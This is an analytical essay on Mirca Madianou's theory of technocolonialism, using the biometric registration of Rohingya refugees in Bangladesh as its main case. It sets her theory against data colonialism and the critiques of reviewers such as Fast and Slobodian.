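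In his summary of Madianou's book, Fast writes that UNHCR itself shared the data with Myanmar, but the evidence from Human Rights Watch does not support that. UNHCR still played a substantial part, because it collected the data knowing that Bangladesh might pass it to Myanmar. UNHCR has since stated that it does not share Rohingya biometric data with Myanmar, which is compatible with Bangladesh having done so.

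The main dispute is about consent. In its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), UNHCR maintains that staff asked each family separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed the answer at least twice and explained that refusing would not affect aid. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said they had believed the registration was only for counting people and giving them access to services. One later found that staff had ticked "yes" to sharing on his receipt without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one man who remembered the question said he had felt unable to refuse because he needed the card.

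Accounts from 24 people are too few to show how often this happened among hundreds of thousands of refugees, and the 24 may not be typical, since 21 were on the lists of people Myanmar had cleared for return. But their accounts are hard to reconcile with UNHCR's claim that every family received counselling and confirmed its choice twice. UNHCR also conceded to Human Rights Watch that a fuller explanation would have helped some refugees, and that it had carried out several risk assessments but not a full data protection impact assessment. Its assurance about refusal covered only the sharing of data with Myanmar, whereas the families who lost food aid in 2025 had refused to give biometrics at all.

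UNHCR's justification was that most Rohingya have no official papers to prove they come from Myanmar, and that a record could protect their right to return. Later events partly support this. ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026) reported that Myanmar had checked 426,545 of the 828,824 people on Bangladesh's list. Of those, Myanmar accepted 308,797 as former residents, accused 4,241 of terrorism and said it could not verify 113,507.

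The same list can therefore help one refugee prove residence and expose another to arrest. Repatriation plans have so far failed, and Human Rights Watch found no forced returns by 2021. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that its monitoring had found no harm from the data sharing. But all 21 interviewees whom Myanmar had cleared for return had hidden in other camps because they feared being sent back.

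Inside Bangladesh, the database is gaining new uses. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists seven government bodies, including the home ministry, the election commission and the telecommunications regulator, that will have access to refugees' data through a new database. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* dates the change to 2026 and says the agency will continue to store and manage the data. UNHCR promises safeguards and says it will share no new categories of data.

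Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* describes a connection between the Rohingya database and Bangladesh's national identity server. The system automatically matches fingerprints to detect refugees who apply for a passport or register to vote as Bangladeshis. Researchers call the use of data beyond its original purpose "function creep". This case is better evidence for surreptitious experimentation than Karim, because the state has found a new use for the fingerprints of people who enrolled to receive aid.

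### Part of the cause, or possible partners

Madianou sees aid organisations as part of the cause of the harm. In her book, she calls the system they form a "humanitarian machine". Fast explains that agencies standardise data so that their systems can exchange it, and automated rules then let them make decisions "without appearing to make decisions". This suits organisations that claim to stand outside politics. Madianou acknowledges that agencies save lives and that many aid workers want change, and some have invited her to help them do better. But she argues that the machine absorbs criticism without changing fundamentally.

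This last claim is difficult to disprove if every reform counts as absorption. In a small counterexample, UNHCR dropped a chatbot in Jordan after a pilot in 2017 and 2018 revealed legal and data protection problems. But a chatbot is much easier to give up than a register on which food distribution depends.

The Rohingya case supports Madianou's argument because UNHCR helped to create the danger as well as the protection. It also shows how much depended on the state. Fast points out that agencies need a government's permission to work in a country, and that governments often attach conditions, including access to data. She considers the decision understandable but does not excuse it.

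Couldry and Mejias place companies at the centre of data colonialism, along with the states that use the companies' data. Aid agencies fit their theory mainly because they use language that justifies extraction. An agency that presents data collection as care makes it look natural and benevolent, as companies do when they promise to connect people. This only partly describes UNHCR's appeal to protection, because the card did give refugees identification and access to services.

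Mohamed and colleagues are more hopeful. They criticise development projects for paternalism and for faith in technical solutions, but they see clear benefits when UNESCO and UN Global Pulse, the United Nations' data innovation initiative, support local AI policy in developing countries. They add that such organisations still belong to the centres of power and must examine their own position. On this view, an aid body could be a partner in "co-development", in which the people who will live with a system help to design it. The Rohingya strikers, who complained that nobody had consulted them, were asking for something close to that. However, designing the card with refugees would not have stopped Bangladesh from sending their data to Myanmar.

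### What each proposes

Couldry and Mejias want to change how a whole society treats data. Mohamed and colleagues list six tasks from Couldry and Mejias's book: rethinking the purpose of data, recovering well-being, naming other ways of seeing the world, attending to gender, protection, and building different social relations. All six are meant to direct data use towards social goals. None deals specifically with trials or aid, and they would be of little use to an official in a refugee camp.

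Some of the tactics Mohamed and colleagues recommend are tools that a design team could adopt. Data sheets record what a dataset contains and leaves out, and "model cards" record the assumptions and limits of an AI system. Citizens' juries and joint research with communities bring in people whom designers would otherwise miss. In one of their examples, users exposed the faults of a system for scoring toxic language, and its developers documented improvements in later versions. A data sheet for the Rohingya register would have had to record that the register lacked the category "Rohingya", but it could not have made anyone add the category.

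Human Rights Watch makes the most specific proposals for registration. It wants UNHCR to keep data for aid strictly separate from data for repatriation, let refugees withdraw their consent, and have an independent body supervise its impact assessments. It also wants donors to require yearly audits of data protection. These measures would directly address the 2018 failures but leave the aid system largely unchanged.

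To change that system, Madianou's book calls for a humanitarianism based on social justice, technology that communities help to build, and organised solidarity with people who refuse. Fast welcomes the attempt but finds the proposals so broad that they remain "somewhat obscure and amorphous". The clearest precedent in the book is Ukraine, where civil society groups and the government refused to allow biometric registration during the war. The Rohingya, by contrast, were refugees in a country whose government wanted the register and had the police to enforce it.

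## How others have used and criticised technocolonialism, and how Madianou answers

Madianou developed the concept of technocolonialism from cases in refugee camps and disaster zones, mostly in poorer countries. Couldry and Mejias asked whether it also covers poor people in rich countries. Later critics have questioned her choice of cases and her remedies.

### Poor people in rich countries

Madianou complained that some arguments about data colonialism "gloss over" the inequality between North and South. In 2021, Couldry and Mejias raised the reverse objection, pointing out that organisations in the North also extract data from disadvantaged people there. They asked whether technocolonialism excludes those people and, if it doesn't, what special tie it still has to the South.

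They cite Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, which is about American public services. In one of its cases, Indiana hired IBM and other contractors to automate applications for food stamps, health cover and cash benefits. The system treated applicants' mistakes as a "failure to cooperate", and the state denied a million applications in three years.

*Beyond Digital Solutionism* (Mesa Vélez, 2025), a review of Madianou's book, describes a similar case in disaster relief. A household received no help after a cyclone, perhaps because its income came from public transport rather than fishing. A message to the programme's hotline brought only an automated acknowledgement. In both cases, people lost help under an eligibility rule and could not easily reach anyone with the power to reconsider.

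Madianou's definition of technocolonialism nevertheless separates the two cases. It excludes Indiana, which had digital technology, private contractors and state power, but no humanitarian organisation. A colonial legacy is also easier to argue for Black and Native American applicants there than for the many poor white applicants who faced the same software. Eubanks traces such systems to the county poorhouses of nineteenth-century America, which are a closer precedent than any colony.

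But technocolonialism is better understood as tied to people's position in the aid system than to a region. Mesa Vélez lists refugee camps in Greece, a European Union member, among Madianou's research sites, and the people in those camps depend on aid, as the Rohingya do. This is a workable answer to Couldry and Mejias, though it means a very similar harm in Indiana needs another name.

Data colonialism can occur anywhere, so Indiana's location is not a problem for the theory, but the motive is harder to fit. The theory is about data collected for profit, whereas Indiana used data mainly to decide who would receive public money, and the contractors earned fees for running the system. To include Indiana, Couldry and Mejias have to rely on another part of their theory, the claim that extraction also serves to govern people.

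They also have to show that colonialism explains more than race and class do. The sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom analyses discrimination on American platforms through "racial capitalism", without referring to colonialism. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonisers developed racism to justify taking land and wealth, so racial capitalism is best understood as part of colonial history. This is a reasonable argument about origins, but it doesn't show that someone investigating Indiana's software would miss anything by starting with race and poverty.

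In *Data colonialism comes home to the US*, Couldry and Mejias (2025) applied their theory directly to the United States, writing about the federal government after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began its work there. They claim that "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for the business of tracking users, no longer explains events because the point is "not merely to make money", and that Musk's alliance with President Trump "makes absolute sense within colonial history". Both quotations appear in the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the essay, *Data Colonialism Comes Home To The US* (2025).

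The change of emphasis helps them with cases like Indiana, but it loosens a definition that had been based on profit. It also leaves room for simpler explanations. LPE Project's *The Right Understands That All Governance Is Data Governance* attributes DOGE's takeover of the federal bureaucracy to its leaders' understanding of the power that information gives them, and describes the danger as authoritarian. Colonial history would add something only if it explained a feature that a struggle for control of the state does not, such as which groups suffer most. Couldry and Mejias have kept to their approach in *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (2026), which examines how colonialism and capitalism shape AI through data extraction and corporate power.

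Madianou's emphasis on North and South helps explain a dispute over American health aid. According to ProPublica's *Digital Colonialism* (2026), a new health agreement would require Uganda to give the United States access to the data of millions of Ugandans. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan, said his country faced an impossible choice. Americans whose records DOGE obtained can at least vote against the government that did it, but Ugandans have no vote in Washington and could lose health care if their country refuses. Their position resembles that of a refugee who must enrol to get food, except that a whole country depends on the donor.

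In October 2021, Madianou joined Couldry and Mejias on a panel, recorded by Brevini and colleagues, where the speakers compared feudalism, the medieval village and colonialism as ways to understand the platform economy. Couldry and Mejias applied data colonialism to the whole world, "including the Global North". Madianou extended technocolonialism to other sectors through "tech-for-good", but not to other places, and she still described aid as flowing from North to South.

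Couldry and Mejias published their question online on 9 November 2021, about three weeks after the panel, so Madianou's paper was not a reply to the published question. The closest she comes to an answer is a remark from 2019 that some of her arguments "may have wider applicability", but that the combination of technology, capitalism and colonial legacies disproportionately affects refugees and other recipients of aid. Her position had changed little by December 2025, when the abstract for her talk at the Oxford Internet Institute again referred to unequal power between the global South and North.

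### Whether "colonialism" is the right word

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies digital labour, warned in 2017 against using "colonial" for every unequal relationship between countries. Couldry and Mejias summarise his two objections. The "neocolonialism pitfall" is assuming that any international power relation works like neocolonialism. "Orientalism" is treating formerly colonised countries as victims of outside power, incapable of change or action of their own. Casilli still proposed a version of decolonial thinking, one that concentrates on whose knowledge and whose voice count.

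Couldry and Mejias think that Madianou avoids orientalism because she affirms that people in the Global South resist. She does describe refugees resisting, including in the Rohingya strike, but in her account their actions rarely change the outcome, and in 2019 she concluded that the inequalities of power were "too steep to overcome". York finds that the book's chapter on resistance comes late and is somewhat underdeveloped, and that Madianou concentrates on how domination reproduces itself.

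Casilli's point about orientalism applied to countries as well as individuals. Bangladesh had its own reasons for registering the Rohingya, and it decided what to send to Myanmar. Madianou's logic of securitisation and her later addition of state power to the definition allow for such decisions. However, the risk of the neocolonialism pitfall grows with the share of the harm that comes from a formerly colonised government's own choices. To call the registration colonial, Madianou has to rely on the history of biometrics and the aid system, not on who ordered it.

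In 2019 Madianou gave two reasons for preferring "colonialism" to "imperialism". The first is that colonialism emphasises the extraction of resources, from minerals to labour, which connects it with both capitalism and data. This is not decisive, since empires extracted resources too. The second reason is more persuasive. Older theories of media imperialism assume a clear centre, the United States, whereas her account has many centres. A UN agency, a Bangladeshi ministry and a private contractor can all take part in the same registration without serving one empire.

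Neocolonialism usually means controlling poorer countries indirectly after independence, and critics had applied the word to humanitarian aid long before Madianou wrote. On the 2021 panel, she justified a new term by arguing that technology helps renew colonial legacies. One way to test this is to ask what an agency could have done on paper. Officials could have left "Rohingya" off a form, as Myanmar's census had shown, but they could not have automatically compared hundreds of thousands of fingerprints with those of passport applicants. The new term is therefore more useful for linked databases than for the labels on an identity card.

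The historian Quinn Slobodian criticises the whole vocabulary of digital empire in *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter. His main targets include Couldry and Mejias, but he does not discuss Madianou. He argues that people under colonial rule could hardly miss it, whereas most users don't notice companies collecting their data. Users also enjoy their devices. More than half of Americans have a stake in technology companies through shares, pensions or other funds, so many users profit from the system that exploits them. Slobodian accepts that the word "empire" can mobilise people against injustice, but thinks it adds little to the analysis.

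These objections are much weaker against technocolonialism. Refugees in Bangladesh noticed the registration and went on strike against it, and few people in refugee camps have a stake in an American pension fund. Slobodian's description of empire also supports Madianou on one point, because he says that empires ruled through local intermediaries and delegated power. That is closer to her account of agencies, contractors and host governments than to an all-powerful centre.

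His remedy, national sovereignty, is less useful to refugees. He gives the example of Brazil's efforts to keep data and data centres in the country. For the Rohingya, sovereign governments are part of the problem, because Bangladesh wanted the register and Myanmar refuses to recognise them as citizens.

Bot Populi's review criticises Madianou's book for passing too quickly over this question of citizenship. It draws on the theorist Ariella Azoulay, who contrasts protected citizens, for whom a cyclone is an exception that calls for urgent help, with people without full citizenship, such as those in a refugee camp, for whom disaster is a permanent condition. Madianou applies one concept to both Filipino typhoon survivors and stateless Rohingya. The Filipinos could make claims on their own government, and being left off an aid list did not expose them to deportation. Citizenship may therefore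 be a better predictor than colonial history of how dangerous a database will be, even if colonial history helps explain why aid agencies built it.

### The missing benefits

Larissa Fast, who has worked in both humanitarian policy and universities, reviewed Madianou's book in February 2026 together with two others on digital aid, one by Fleur Johns and one by Kristin Bergtora Sandvik. Fast found the analysis in all three convincing, but thought that they favoured harmful cases and left the benefits of technology mostly unexamined. All three books discuss several of the same examples, including the WFP's data platform SCOPE, its partnership with Palantir and the iris scans supplied by IrisGuard. These examples come from the largest and richest agencies and may not be typical of the sector.

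Fast's main counterexample is the Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 to 2016. Many frontline health workers had no phone credit or reliable internet connection. When their reports did not arrive, officials assumed there were no cases, which slowed efforts to contain the disease. In another part of the response, organisations used a text-messaging platform to share information about rumours. They answered the rumours by text and on community radio, and changed some of their own work as a result. Fast knows this case well from co-writing a study of it for USAID, the American government's aid agency, but that also makes it less independent as evidence.

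In 2019, Madianou had used the same epidemic as a warning, because mobile phone companies had shared their users' data with non-profit organisations and the emergency had overridden the usual safeguards. The two accounts are compatible, since they concern different uses of technology, and Fast acknowledges the risks to patients' privacy. But either account alone would give a misleading idea of what digital tools did during the epidemic.

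Fast's objection matters more for some of Madianou's claims than for others. A few harmful cases are enough to show that technocolonialism happens and how it works, but not how common it is or whether the harm outweighs the good. The book's subtitle, *When Technology for Good is Harmful*, also raises the question of what conditions make technology harmful, which can't be answered without cases where a similar tool helped.

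Madianou earlier conceded that not all innovations are problematic and that aid saves lives. This is relevant to the objection, but she acknowledged these benefits without weighing them. In 2019 she wrote that technocolonialism operates "along a continuum", but she gave no rule for placing a new tool on it. One possible rule is to ask whether people lose something essential by refusing the tool. A Rohingya family that refuses biometric registration may lose its food, whereas a rumour service can work without making food depend on a text message.

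### What could count against the theory

Madianou claims that the humanitarian machine absorbs criticism "without fundamental change". This can be tested if someone specifies beforehand which changes would be fundamental. Her account of power suggests some, such as letting refugees refuse biometrics and still receive food, or giving a refugee committee the right to stop a project. If agencies made such changes because of criticism and kept them when money was short, her claim would be wrong. UNHCR's refusal to exempt families in Bangladesh from biometrics in 2025 supports her claim, but this is evidence from only one country, whose government wanted the register.

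Evidence from Ukraine may point the other way. Fast reports that aid recipients there have invoked a "right to be forgotten" and asked organisations to delete their data. If organisations complied and kept helping them, recipients would have gained real control over their data, but Fast does not say how many organisations did so. Even a good result in Ukraine would be hard to extend to Bangladesh, where the government would still have its copy of a record after UNHCR deleted its own.

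Madianou's claim that agencies often fail to act on feedback is easier to check. The Ebola rumour service shows that information from a community can change a response, but one case doesn't refute a claim about what often happens. Records from a large sample of projects could show whether the claim is true.

The closure of USAID in 2025 provides another chance to test Madianou's argument. Fast points out that the agency had paid for much of the data infrastructure that humanitarian organisations rely on. If donors' demands for figures drive data collection, organisations that lost this funding should collect less. But if they collect more, to save on staff or compete for the remaining money, Madianou could also attribute that to the logic of audit. For the test to be fair, she would have to state her prediction before the results were known.

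### Reviews and borrowed uses

Most of the published reaction is favourable, though Fast and Bot Populi test the concept more than the other reviewers do. York accepts the main argument but would have liked more on alternatives that refugees and migrants themselves have devised. She adds that this omission fits Madianou's purpose, which was to explain a system of power rather than catalogue dissent.

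Mesa Vélez mainly explains and recommends the book. She reports that it draws on more than 180 interviews, compared with 37 for the 2019 article, so objections to the article's small sample apply less to the book. She also thinks the argument could apply to international development, philanthropy and government. That would reopen the question about American welfare offices, but she does not work through a case from any of these fields.

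*Rethinking digital humanitarianism*, a Monash Lens article whose author has done fieldwork in Cox's Bazar, describes the digital systems there as "deeply entangled" with technocolonialism. It defines the term as the use of digital tools for power, surveillance and control in ways that echo colonial domination. This is looser than Madianou's definition, which requires humanitarian structures and market forces to converge. The article also gives no finding from the fieldwork that could have counted against the concept. It is more useful for its practical standards, one of which is that people should be able to withhold their data without losing vital services.

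The reviewers draw different practical lessons from the book. York thinks organisations testing biometric or AI tools in camps should treat the book as "a mandate to halt certain experiments altogether". Fast wants detailed guidance for people who have to run programmes with less money, and considers complete withdrawal from digital technology impractical. These positions are compatible, since an agency can cancel a chatbot trial and keep its supply database. Fast also recognises a problem with asking for such guidance, because many concrete measures "only scratch at the surface" of the harm. Guidance that any agency could follow immediately would probably leave the aid system much as it is.

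Madianou has begun to address remedies, though not in reply to Fast. The abstract for her undated talk, *Resisting Technocolonialism*, starts from the need to answer "what can be done?" It describes her research with Charlie Hill and Hayso Thako in refugee camps in Thailand, where participants used art and other visual methods to express what they would value in a digital identity system. The abstract mentions neither Fast's review nor Couldry and Mejias's question about the Global North. Fast's review appeared after the book and the Oxford talk, so neither could have answered it.

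The Thai project is more specific than the book's call for technology that communities help to build, because it has a method, a place and a particular kind of system to redesign. It also gives refugees a say before the design is settled, which the Rohingya did not have. Its practical value will depend on whether the agencies and officials who run the camps' identity systems adopt anything the participants asked for.
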